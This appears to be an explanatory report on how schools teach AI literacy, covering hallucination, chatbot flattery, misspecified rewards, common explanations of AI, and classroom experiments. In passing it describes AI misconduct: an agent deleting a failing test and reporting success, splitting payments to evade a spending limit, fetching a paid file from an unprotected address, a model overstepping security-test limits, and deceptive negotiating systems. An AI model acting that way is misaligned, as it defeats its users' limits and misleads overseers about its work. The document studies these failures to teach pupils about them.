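The best errors for teaching may be the ones nobody planned. A teacher posting as klett, in *Lesson 2*, a thread on Code.org's forum, noticed that the course's AI miscounted the records in a dataset and gave each pupil a different total. Another teacher had seen the same thing and suggested treating it as an example of hallucination. A wrong total looks exactly like a right one, and pupils can discover the problem by glancing at a neighbour's screen. (They would still have to count the records to find out who, if anyone, had the right number.)

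### Checking claims, and what it costs

Charleston's course for middle and high school pupils moves from pictures to text. It uses familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, to show that the reply may include made-up studies presented with complete confidence. It then advises pupils to "always verify" any factual information from generative AI, especially for classwork.

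AI for Education's *Hallucination Detective* is a longer exercise on the same subject, a 90-minute lesson with versions for younger and older secondary pupils. The class studies a real case, designs a test for a chatbot, fact-checks its answers, then presents the risks and suggests ways to reduce them. Designing the test is the most valuable part, because pupils have to predict where the chatbot will fail and then find out whether they were right. This can teach them things that a warning would not. For example, a pupil might expect mistakes about the Second World War but find them only in answers about the school's own football team.

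Neither description specifies how much checking is enough. *Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a tip sheet for parents from the American research institute Brookings, says children should check at least three other reliable sources before they use information from AI or base a decision on it. Brookings says that schools with a rigorous approach to misinformation follow this practice.

Few fourteen-year-olds will keep following the three-source rule, because it takes too long. If a pupil takes twelve facts from a chatbot for an essay and needs two minutes to find and read each source, checking three sources per fact means 36 searches and 72 minutes of work. If 2% of the chatbot's facts are wrong, that is five hours of checking per mistake, on average.

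Checking takes much less time per mistake found when the chatbot is less reliable. Brookings cites a test in which about a third of one OpenAI model's answers to factual questions about people contained false information. At that rate, the twelve facts would include about four mistakes, or one for every 18 minutes of checking. So the rule makes sense for obscure facts about individuals but is excessive for the area of a trapezium, which is one of the tip sheet's sample questions. Brookings seems to recognise this, since the accompanying activity asks for only one credible source.

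Checking three sources also amounts to checking only one if two of them copied the third. A pupil who has read three reliable accounts of photosynthesis has little need for the chatbot's version. A more workable rule would be to check one good source for any fact the argument depends on, and a second, independent one if a mistake would matter or the first source is doubtful.

Some lessons teach a shortcut to accuracy that doesn't work. *Interacting with Language Models* teaches "temperature", a setting that controls how often a chatbot picks a less probable word. Pupils learn to choose a low temperature where accuracy matters, and the teacher's notes list "AI might be fine in journalism if the temperature is very low" as an acceptable conclusion. But a low temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps only if its most probable answer is correct. Suppose a model assigns probabilities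 of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible birthdays for someone, and the second is right. At a temperature of 1, it gives the right date 35% of the time. At 0.1, it raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales them to about 79%, 21% and 1%, so it gives the right date only 21% of the time. The notes include a warning that temperature makes little difference in the final exercises, so an attentive class could discover the problem.

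### Noticing flattery

In *‘Just Say No’ Didn’t Keep Teens Off Drugs*, an opinion article for Education Week, the English teacher David Nurenberg (2026) writes that his high school pupils sometimes "invite" a chatbot to join their discussion of a novel. They are thrilled at first, but grow frustrated with the chatbot's repetition, its failure to understand their questions and "particularly its sycophancy". Eventually they groan and ask him to shut Claude up. He suspects that they have learned something about human interaction.

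Pupils have probably noticed that chatbots flatter them, though this may not protect them. In a group discussion, everyone hears the chatbot praise every comment, including the silly ones, and the praise soon loses its value. A pupil working alone on a college application essay sees praise for only one piece of work and wants to believe it. Pupils are also annoyed only by flattery they can recognise. *Check My Work?* (2025), a study of language models in education, examines a less obvious problem, in which a model defers to a wrong answer that a pupil mentions while asking for help. Such a reply need not contain any compliments. Mishra (2025), in *The Yes-Bot Problem*, reports research in which pupils' suggestions swung the answers of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, by 30% and those of the larger GPT-4o by 8%, though both models are now old.

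In another of Nurenberg's exercises, pupils word the same search in different ways, such as "is abortion safe" and "is abortion murder", and see how the results change. They also practise asking what a summary has left out. Both habits would help someone who wants honest feedback on an essay, because they draw attention to what the wording of a question reveals about the person asking it.

The most complete lesson on flattery is "The Flattery Problem", from the curriculum publisher Conceptual Academy. Its *Teacher's Guide* sets out a 50-minute class in which pupils use two versions of a chatbot called Alia. Both run on the same model, currently ChatGPT, and differ only in their system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything.

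1. **Introduction (7 minutes).** The teacher explains that Alia is a "wrapper", a layer of customisation on top of another company's model, and that most AI tools are built this way.
2. **Experiment (12 minutes).** Pupils put the same prompts to both versions without knowing which is which. They might say that homework is mostly a waste of time, or propose a business selling phone cases.
3. **Small groups (5 minutes).** They discuss which version was more pleasant, which was more honest and which they would trust.
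4. **Reveal (7 minutes).** The teacher identifies the flattering version and shows its instructions, which tell it to compliment the user's reasoning often, to stress an idea's strengths and to avoid words such as "actually" and "however".
5. **Discussion (11 minutes).** The class considers when encouragement helps and when it does harm, using cases such as college essays and business decisions.
6. **Protection and reflection (8 minutes).** Pupils review ways to protect themselves and write in a journal.

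The two versions differ only in their instructions, so pupils can attribute any difference in behaviour to the instructions, which they could not do by comparing ChatGPT with Claude. The teacher also asks which version they preferred and which they would trust with an important decision. According to the guide, most pupils will probably choose a different version for each question, and teachers should treat this as normal and not shame anyone.

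The lesson has two weaknesses. First, the flattering Alia is a caricature that opens with lines like "What a fantastic idea!", and the three sample prompts all concern matters of opinion, so pupils don't see a chatbot give up a correct answer under pressure. Second, the lesson presents the normal Alia as honest, even though it also runs on a model whose developer trained it on human ratings. Pupils may leave thinking that a chatbot is honest unless someone has told it to flatter.

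The guide mentions, in a table of links to other lessons, that flattery may result from training in which people rewarded agreeable answers. But its main explanation is commercial, as it is in the OECD and European Commission's framework and in Common Sense Media's *Designed to Feel Human*, a 45-minute lesson that lists sycophancy among the "design choices" that make a chatbot feel human. A teacher could correct both weaknesses in ten minutes by giving the normal Alia the same sum in two new conversations, once on its own and once with a wrong answer and the words "I got this, is it right?"

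Education Week (2026) reports advice that pupils counter a chatbot's flattery by explicitly asking it to take the other side. This is useful in a quarrel with a friend, where the chatbot has only the pupil's account. However, a chatbot told to object will find objections to a good plan as well as a bad one. A New York teacher in the same article thinks pupils also need to see what real support looks like, presumably from a person.

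### Giving a system the wrong goal

The Alia lesson also demonstrates a specification failure, since the chatbot does exactly what its instructions ask and the user gets bad advice. In an extension, stronger pupils write system prompts that would cause other problems. *Interacting with Language Models* starts with a similar puzzle, a chatbot with a hidden purpose. It answers most questions with "I'm not interested in that", and pupils try different topics until they discover that its instructions only allow it to recommend food. They then read a model card that states the purpose. In both lessons the strange behaviour is deliberate, and pupils trace it to a person who wrote the instruction. Neither lesson shows a sensible-looking instruction or reward going wrong by accident.

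Training a small system with rewards would show this, and several publishers have most of the material needed. Among the large free collections, the best lesson on rewards is *How Do Machines Learn?* from Day of AI, a programme that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It takes two to three hours and uses Scratch, a programming language in which children join coloured blocks.

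In the first part, pupils build a side-scrolling game and add an opponent that follows rules they write. In the second, they switch on an opponent that learns by reinforcement. It keeps a "Q-table" of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation, and updates the estimates as it plays. Pupils try different tables, sensors and learning rates and watch the effect. In the third part, they play one another's games, compare how well the opponents learned, and discuss where trial and error would be unsafe.

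This is an excellent introduction, and the question about safety is a good one. But the published summary describes rewards only as something agents use to improve, and includes no step in which pupils choose a bad reward. A simple example shows what they miss. Suppose a class wants an opponent that runs through a course of fixed obstacles, and takes off one point for each crash. The opponent starts with an estimate of 0 for both running and standing still. After each attempt it adjusts the estimate like this (leaving out later rewards for simplicity):

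new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

After one crash, the estimate for running is −0.5 if the learning rate is 0.5, and −0.1 if the rate is 0.1. Standing still has never lost points, so its estimate stays at 0. At either rate, the opponent now favours standing still, which earns the highest score available. Pupils cannot fix this by adjusting the learning rate, because the fault is in the reward. They would have to add points for progress, and then check the new reward for further loopholes.

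A well-known real case would complement this exercise. *Case Study* (2025), from the textbook publisher Broadview Press, describes an AI agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising points. The agent found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing, catching fire and going backwards. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players. The case is as memorable as the map of the world and should stay useful for much longer, because a better image generator would make the map useless as an example, while a better learner would still circle the lagoon and just collect more points.

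Other lessons come close to the same idea. NuVu Studio's *TRAIN-A-BOT LAB* lets pupils place rewards for a small learning bot, but explains that collecting one teaches the bot that its path "was a good choice", which is true only if the pupil put the reward in a good place. In UT Environmental Science Institute's *Humans vs. AI Game Activity*, groups of pupils play the learner, moving a piece around a blank board and gaining or losing points without knowing the rule. The group with the most points wins. Pupils experience how little they can tell about a score's purpose from the score itself, and a teacher could finish by asking what they think the points were for. In *Reinforcement Learning*, from the Czech organisation AI dětem, pupils play a tiny version of chess with three pawns a side. The system is rewarded for winning, which is also the aim of the game, so the lesson can't show a reward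 that differs from the aim.

Other publishers make the same omission. CodeHS's *Reinforcement Learning* aims to explain how the method works and what its benefits are. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI resources*, partly developed with Google DeepMind, lists modules on understanding AI and solving problems with it, and themes such as ethics and AI safety, but no lesson on rewards or goals. The overview of *AI Foundations*, a course of up to 180 class periods from CodeAI (formerly Code.org), mentions bias and hallucinations but not misdirected goals, although OpenAI, a major investment partner, reviews how the course teaches safety. Day of AI's *Curriculum* includes a unit for 13-year-olds called "AI and Human Oversight", but the unit's description covers the resources AI uses and AI's effects on society.

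*Balancing Act* (Burman, Coney and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching on reinforcement learning as limited and mostly introductory, but difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason. In the study, pupils aged 13 to 16 came to understand the basic ideas after working with a LEGO car and a simulated robot that balances a ball on a beam. MIT RAISE has a module on reward functions for ages 11 to 14, *Win, Lose, Learn*, but it isn't ready to share, according to its web page. University students do get this material, for example in a University of Illinois lecture that covers reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward, and then "AI that lies and cheats".

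### A driving licence for AI

Some schools build a whole course around control. In February 2026, Washington Park High School in Newark, New Jersey, started an elective for final-year pupils. *The Lesson of A.I. Literacy Class* (Singer, 2026) describes the first session. The 18 pupils saw a slide that read "Are you steering the technology or is it steering you?" and compared times when they had scrolled passively through a feed with times when they had chosen what to watch. Mike Taubman, who teaches the course with Scott Kern, compares it to preparing for a driving test. Pupils learn to operate the tools, study how they work, set rules for themselves and propose rules for society.

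The comparison gives teenagers a question they can ask at any time, and it treats not using AI as a normal choice. However, a pupil who is steering can still accept a wrong answer. Adrian Farrell, 18, gave asking a chatbot to check his maths homework as an example of taking charge, but a chatbot checking a pupil's work may agree with a mistake. It is safer to have the chatbot solve the problem without seeing his answer, and then compare the two.

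The teachers accept that the comparison has limits, because chatbots don't yet have the equivalent of seatbelts and airbags. Another difference is that a car goes where the driver steers it, while an agent that meets an obstacle may try a different approach and report that all went well.

For his history class, Kern built a chatbot that challenges pupils' arguments instead of flattering them. When a 17-year-old blamed segregation for the Chicago race riot of 1919, it replied, "Let me push you on this," and asked why the violence had broken out that year. She enjoyed the exchange. Pupils who have used both this chatbot and an agreeable one have seen that the way a chatbot replies depends partly on what someone asked for.

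Accounts like these can show that a lesson fits into a school day and that teenagers will engage with it, and they reveal practical problems that no curriculum writer foresaw, but they can't show that pupils behave differently afterwards. The 18 pupils in Newark chose the course, and Singer saw only its opening weeks. Nurenberg is judging his own lessons, and as a committed critic of AI companies he would be pleased to see his pupils lose their awe of the technology. Schools also rarely invite reporters to watch lessons that fail. One pupil in Newark said that she already felt empowered, which is encouraging but doesn't show that she would notice an invented reference.

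Nurenberg also reports a possible harm. His pupils stop seeing AI as a way to save time once they count the fact-checking, and he now works to keep their scepticism from turning into a general belief that nobody can know what is true. Ray Knauer, a Charleston teacher, similarly wants neither to scare pupils away from AI nor to encourage them to rush to use it. An observer can distinguish a careful pupil from a cynical one only when the AI's answer is right, because both reject wrong answers.

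### How well prepared teachers are

Most of these lessons need a teacher who can improvise when the chatbot does something unexpected. The OECD and European Union report that in 2024 just under 40% of teachers had received training on AI. That figure may overstate how many can improvise in this way, because it presumably includes courses on planning lessons with a chatbot as well as courses on why chatbots invent studies. Gecker and Bynum report that most teachers and teenagers in the United States use AI for schoolwork but have taught themselves, and that very few say they understand it technically or have had formal training in how it works. Brookings adds that only a handful of states require media literacy training for teachers.

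Untrained adults make the mistakes that these lessons warn about. In August 2026, a middle school in Louisville, Kentucky, sent pupils home with a planner whose map labelled Kentucky "Venecky" and whose list of planets included one called Marc. Gizmodo could not find out which tool had made the planner, or why no adult had noticed the errors before it went to the printer.

Districts deal with the shortage partly by giving the work to a few staff. *It's Not Magic* (Langreo, 2025) describes two examples. In Passaic, New Jersey, computer teachers cover AI in a class that all pupils take up to the age of about 14. When a seven- or eight-year-old spotted ChatGPT among one teacher's bookmarks, she explained hallucination by putting a few questions to two chatbots with him. In Washington County, Maryland, school librarians adapted eight lessons from Common Sense Media. Richard Culatta, who heads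 an organisation for teachers' professional development, would prefer teachers of every subject to show pupils how to learn with AI, but concedes that this means training all the teachers instead of one.

In Utah, a team of eight travelled the state and gave more than 150 training sessions with a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider, or at most about $3,300 a session. For teachers who use its chatbot unit, Code.org recommends only an online module of two to three hours and requires no previous experience of computer science or AI. That is probably enough to run the lesson as written, but a teacher would need to know more to explain why the chatbot still gave wrong answers after the class had turned the temperature down.

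## Whether the standard explanations predict how systems fail

People who take a short course on AI will remember only a sentence or two about what AI is. Three such sentences recur in the programmes: AI predicts likely words, AI doesn't understand or intend anything, and AI is a tool that people control. All three have serious defenders and are true in some sense, but they can still leave people with the wrong expectations.

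The table shows what careful learners would expect if they knew only one of the sentences. These expectations come from reasoning, and real learners may draw other conclusions.

| Failure | "AI predicts likely words" | "AI doesn't understand or intend anything" | "AI is a tool that people control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Expected, including the confident style | Expected, but too often and in too many subjects | Blamed on the user's prompt |
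| Flattery | Expected only if the learner also knows about training on approval | Not expected | Not expected |
| Pursuing the wrong goal | Little warning | Half expected: following an instruction to the letter | Not expected |
| Deception by a model | Little warning | Ruled out | Ruled out unless a person arranged it |
| Limits of oversight | No warning | Underestimated, because errors should be easy to spot | Ruled out |

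### "AI predicts likely words"

Tyler Austin Harper gave a strong version of this explanation in The Atlantic in June 2025, writing that language models work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes him in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) and considers the description misleading. One of her readers replied that Harper is correct, because every language model predicts the next word at every stage of its production and later training only shifts the predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, since a finished chatbot still assigns probabilities to possible next words, picks one, and repeats.

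The explanation works best for invented references. A reference has five parts in a fixed form: author, year, title, journal and page numbers. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. All five will look plausible, but the whole reference will be right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A learner who reasoned this way would rightly expect perfect formatting, an author who works in the field, and more errors on obscure topics than on famous ones.

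Piper shows what word prediction looks like on its own. She installed GPT-2, an old model that has had only the first step of training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued her question with a clause about "the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", although no American president resigned until 1974.

Flattery is harder to derive from word prediction. People on the internet often disagree with opinions they read, so a learner who knew only that chatbots predict words might expect them to be argumentative. The learner also needs to know that developers then train the model on people's approval, which makes agreeable words more likely. Piper includes this step in her summary, which describes chatbots as machines that interpret text and find the response their creators would approve of most.

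The explanation that models predict the next word gives very little warning that an agent might work around a restriction. Suppose an agent has to download a report and the website charges a fee. The agent's next text could be an apology to the user, a request for money, or a command that fetches the file from an unprotected address on the site. All of these are sequences of words, and training that rewards completed downloads makes the command more likely. Word prediction is compatible with whatever the agent does next, so it can't help anyone foresee it. This resolves much of the disagreement between Piper and her reader, because the reader is right about the mechanism and Piper is right that it is a poor guide to behaviour.

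"One word at a time" also suggests a system that cannot look ahead. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), a blog post, gives rhyming poetry as a counterexample, because a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word of a line will usually get stuck. Anthropic's researchers found structures inside a model that represent the coming rhyme, and altering these structures changed the model's behaviour. The post treats leaving out reinforcement learning as an even bigger omission. Both omissions matter for agents, which have to work towards a result over many steps.

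A longer sentence that still fits on a slide would fix most of this: "AI predicts likely words, and later training changes which words are likely by rewarding answers that people approve of and work that passes tests."

### "AI doesn't understand or intend anything"

This explanation is partly philosophical. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that descriptions of AI should distinguish what systems achieve from unsupported claims about consciousness, intentionality, understanding or moral agency. Teachers also have a practical reason to make this distinction, since many pupils confide in chatbots. The Council of Europe's policy brief *A three-dimensional AI literacy framework* warns that users often mistakenly think AI systems have human-like intentions or understanding.

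Some errors fit the explanation very well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) mention models that say 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The researchers also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model worked out in its preliminary reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", then apologised and said it was true. People who understand addition don't normally do this.

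Explanations of AI go wrong when they move from claims about what happens inside a system to claims about what it can do. Lists of what AI lacks often include critical thinking and originality. A learner who believed such a list would expect AI to be bad at finding flaws in an argument and unable to produce a result that nobody had published. Events in 2026 contradict both expectations.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

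*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

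This is a good test case because a proof checker rejects an argument that contains an invalid step, even if it sounds right. Claude also can't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

The objection that Alpöge supplied the originality has some force against the Riemann proof but very little against the 377 results OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with those results, most of which came from a single prompt.

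Torres also reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Looking for the weak step in a long argument is a large part of what teachers mean by critical thinking.

All this may not refute the claim about inner understanding. Someone can consistently believe that Claude helped prove the hypothesis and has no idea what a prime number is. Human mathematicians are in a slightly similar position for now, because the checks show that the proof is valid but not why it works. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about ten working years to read at five minutes a page.

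The proof is also weak evidence about everyday answers. When Claude works in Lean, the proof checker rejects every failed attempt, but no similar check catches a false statement about a minor poet before it reaches a pupil. Learners can therefore expect uneven performance, often strongest where a reliable check filters out mistakes.

The claim about intent leads to a similar error. A chess program presumably has no intentions, but it will still take an unprotected queen. A learner who thinks a system without intentions cannot pursue a goal will expect an agent to stop at the first obstacle and will believe its report afterwards. Training a system on results can make it persist past obstacles and give misleading reports, whether or not it has intentions.

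Lack of understanding also doesn't fully explain the incidents in security tests. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it recognised that real harm had become more likely. A learner who blamed poor understanding would have expected the clearer information to stop the model.

Son and Xu, two researchers in Los Angeles, offer a better version in an article in Stuff (2026). They want people to keep in mind both that AI systems can do surprisingly complex things and that these systems don't do them the way humans do.

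### "AI is a tool that people control"

Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive AI Literacy*, want students to see AI as a tool "to be wielded with purpose and skepticism". They argue against the belief that everyone must adopt AI and that schools can only adapt to it. A student who thinks of AI as a tool can question its output, use it for one task and refuse it for another. As a claim about who should decide and who is responsible, this is right. Anthropic was responsible for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and calling Claude a tool makes that clear.

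However, the sentence also sounds like a description of how AI behaves. Tools do what their users make them do, so a learner would expect bad results to come from bad handling. That leads to the lesson in the American text-message course that vague prompts cause useless output. Nobody expects a tool to flatter its users or find a way around the restrictions they set.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute set the task and ran the simulated network, which gave them more control over the model than most users will have. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still overstepped the limits of the exercise in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

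Suppose a father asks an agent to book a campsite and forbids any payment over £200. The cheapest pitch costs £260, so the agent makes two payments of £130. This follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose, which was to limit the total. A prepaid card with £200 on it would have prevented this. The father is responsible for the spending whether he relies on the rule or the card, but only the card gives him control over the total.

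Tadimalla and colleagues recognise the difference. They cite research suggesting that requiring "humans in the loop" may be ineffective and may shift blame to people who cannot control the decisions. The short sentence about tools leaves out that qualification. A teacher could restore it by saying that people are responsible for what AI does, so they have to make sure in advance that they can stop it.

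### Should teachers say "goal" and "deceive"?

Improving these explanations usually means talking about what an agent is trying to do. Many researchers object to that because they worry about anthropomorphism, or describing or treating a machine as if it had human traits.

One objection to anthropomorphism is that it leads to misplaced trust. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) warns that users may take human-like behaviour as a sign of real intelligence, emotion or intent, and rely on the system too much. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) adds that misplaced trust may lead people to become emotionally dependent or disclose sensitive information.

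Another objection is that saying "the AI decided" can hide the responsibility of the people and institutions that built the system, configured it and profit from it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out. The review expresses hope for a deliberately non-anthropomorphic vocabulary.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, argues that to deceive, an agent must mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth. Researchers who can't establish both by experiment should be cautious about using the word "deception".

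The opposing argument is that people can predict a system's behaviour by describing it in human terms. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". An observer who watches the first half of an agent's run and infers a goal can forecast the second half far better than one who doesn't infer a goal. The study makes no claim about mental states, and it concedes that the model's written reasoning fluctuates, so it is often hard to tell whether the model holds a particular belief at a given moment.

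Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model from the Assistant, the character whose lines it generates, as one would a novelist from a character. They make the bolder case that it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if attributing them to the model may be risky.

The best evidence for explaining models' behaviour in terms of character comes from an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In unrelated conversations, the models began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Word prediction gives no obvious reason for the difference, but thinking about character does, because someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is just following instructions.

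Marks and colleagues work at a company that makes an AI assistant, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. They expect a model to have human-like intentions, but they add that its abilities limit how well it carries them out, a qualification that teachers could use. Human comparisons may help people guess what an agent will try to do, but they are a bad guide to which tasks it will get wrong. Piper goes too far when she writes in The Argument that for almost any computer task, the best prediction is what a very smart, very motivated human would do, because such a person can count the coffee mugs in a picture and a model may fail to.

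Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. Four groups of American adults read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, and 815 people passed the reading test.

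When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and one was inconclusive. But the articles about risk made people less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely if people's confidence had changed than if it hadn't. The content of the articles seems to have mattered more than whether they used human terms.

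The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about trust. Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, responsibility and society, but not whether participants would accept a particular answer from a chatbot. Their result on fears of losing control was inconclusive for language models. They also tested only a single reading session, and years of hearing about AI that "thinks" could have a larger effect. Much of the concern about trust involves chatbots that talk like people rather than teachers who talk about an agent's goal.

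Teachers can often use neutral wording. "Invented a reference" is clearer than "hallucinated", and "was rewarded for" is more informative than "wanted". A teacher can accurately say that an agent "gave a misleading report of its work" without establishing what the model privately represented, as the test in *Lessons from a Chimp* would require.

The word "goal" is harder to replace. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program fails and then reports that all the tests passed. If the teacher calls these two errors, pupils may expect the next error to be random. If the teacher says that the agent's goal is to make the tests pass, pupils will expect its next shortcut to serve that goal too, and they will know where to look for it. Son and Xu's picture of AI as a "button-pushing explorer" conveys some of this without human terms. The explorer acts, observes and adjusts, so if one approach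 is blocked, it will presumably try another. This describes an agent well, but it is a poor description of a chatbot that makes up someone's birthday.

The sensible compromise is to keep the word "goal", explain once that it means the result the system's behaviour tends towards, and name the company when discussing who is responsible.

### Habits, causes or politics

Courses are short, and educators disagree about how to use the time. Some want to build lasting habits of checking, some want to teach why systems fail, and others prioritise social and political judgement.

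The Council of Europe's brief belongs to the last group. It divides AI literacy into technological, practical and human dimensions, and emphasises the human one, meaning AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It rejects a detailed list of measurable skills, partly because such a list may soon be out of date. Tadimalla and colleagues similarly want universities to have oversight councils, disclose when they use AI in admissions or grading, and let people contest automated decisions.

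This position is strongest where individuals cannot check a system's output. An applicant rejected by an automated system, for example, never sees the output. But political judgement also depends on understanding the systems correctly. Citizens deciding whether a council may let agents issue parking fines should know that an agent can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose.

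People who know what causes AI failures can apply that knowledge to new products. Son and Xu argue that what agents learn depends on what developers reward, which makes many failures "downright predictable". They mention negotiating systems that use deceptive tactics to serve a client. A learner who understood this could ask what any new system was rewarded for. However, people can know why errors happen and still fail to notice them.

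Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, builds a whole course around that difficulty. He teaches at Neapolis University in Cyprus, and his framework has eight learning outcomes, with "trust calibration" as the foundation. For every output, learners make one of three decisions:

- **Accept** it, because it is reliable enough for the task.
- **Verify** it independently.
- **Escalate** it to a human expert.

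They practise by sorting tasks with traffic-light colours. A birthday poem is green, and a clause in a legal contract is red.

Komissarov argues that telling students about failures isn't enough. He relies on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. According to this theory, people who rebut a weakened version of a persuasive argument are better at resisting the full version later. Komissarov expects learners to go through enthusiasm, then disillusionment when an AI failure harms them in some way, and finally calibration. He describes flattery as output optimised for users' approval, not as deliberate manipulation, so his course can explain its cause without making the machine sound malicious.

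One of his students asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method. The AI praised the method at length but missed a fundamental error in the design, which another student spotted at once. After that, the first student always asked "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval. Another student let an AI design a whole application, which then produced wrong results during a live demonstration. From then on, that student accepted AI code for individual functions but designed the structure and wrote the tests independently.

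These stories are plausible, but they are weak evidence. The course had 57 students and no control group, and Komissarov acknowledges that he may have selectively noticed cases that fitted his theory. Research on misinformation offers some indirect support. In a field experiment he cites, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube adverts to about 5.4 million users, and those who watched became better at recognising manipulative content. When he wrote the paper, nobody had tested whether the method works for AI failures. He also notes that such effects weaken after about 13 days without a reminder.

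The three decisions are easy to remember, and they treat accepting an answer as a skill, which discourages learners from rejecting everything. They suit chatbots better than agents, which may act before anyone has decided whether to verify. Before an agent starts a task, users need to make a fourth decision, about what it will be able to do. "Escalate" also assumes that an expert is available and can judge the answer, which won't always be true. When Alpöge released his proof, experts vetted the statement of the hypothesis, but software had to check the 17 million lines.

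Komissarov's explanation of hallucination as a property of generative architecture is also incomplete, since Kalai and colleagues showed that the way developers score models encourages guessing. A learner who thinks hallucination is built in will see no point in asking a model to say "I don't know", although models can sometimes do so.

Habits and causes are therefore less separate than the dispute suggests. A pupil who doubts a date from a chatbot should look it up, but one who doubts its praise should ask again without revealing whose work it is, and one who doubts an agent should limit its access. Pupils need to know the cause of each failure to choose between these responses, because "always check" doesn't distinguish between them. A course with only two hours could teach one habit for each failure and explain the cause in a sentence.

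Komissarov proposes judging courses by whether their graduates make different decisions about trust from people who never took them. He wants a randomised trial that compares staged exposure to failures with ordinary instruction and with no teaching, and that measures how people use AI some time afterwards.

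## Experiments on whether teaching improves checking

Two experiments in European schools tested whether pupils handle a chatbot's answers better after learning how it fails. In France, pupils who had taken a two-hour workshop questioned the chatbot more often than pupils who hadn't. In Estonia, pupils who had read a short text still accepted about half of ChatGPT's wrong answers, and they rejected more of its right ones. The two experiments taught pupils different things and gave them different tasks, which explains most of the apparent conflict between the results.

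### A two-hour workshop in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who took a workshop with 40 who did not, all aged 13 to 15 and from the same school. The workshop explained how a language model generates text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. The class then discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Afterwards, small groups practised on topics unrelated to the later test. Each group received a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it and judged the reply. If the reply fell short, they rewrote the prompt or asked another question.

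Two days later, every pupil spent 90 minutes on six science problems with a chatbot to help. The problems were on paper, so nobody could paste them in. Each came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts were underspecified, meaning they left out information the chatbot needed. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
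| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The most impressive result is that the workshop group asked follow-up questions about twice as often as the group without it. The difference in accepting prompts is smaller than it looks. Each pupil saw three underspecified prompts, and pupils accepted an average of two without the workshop and about one and a half with it.

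It is also unclear whether the workshop made pupils better at telling good prompts from bad ones. The workshop group scored higher on a combined measure of this ability, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .150). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. In support of this, when pupils without the workshop replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about four points out of 20 lower than when they kept it. Workshop pupils' scores showed no such drop, so they had probably learned something about how to write a replacement.

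The gain in final scores was about one point out of 20 and only just statistically significant (p = .040). That p-value may be too low, because whole classes were assigned to the workshop according to the school timetable. Pupils in a class share a science teacher, so their scores are not independent, but the analysis treated them as if they were. If classes had 23 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores lay between classes, the 116 pupils would provide only as much information as 116 / (1 + 22 × 0.1) ≈ 36 independent ones. A one-point gain would not be statistically significant in a sample of that size, though the gap in follow-up questions might be.

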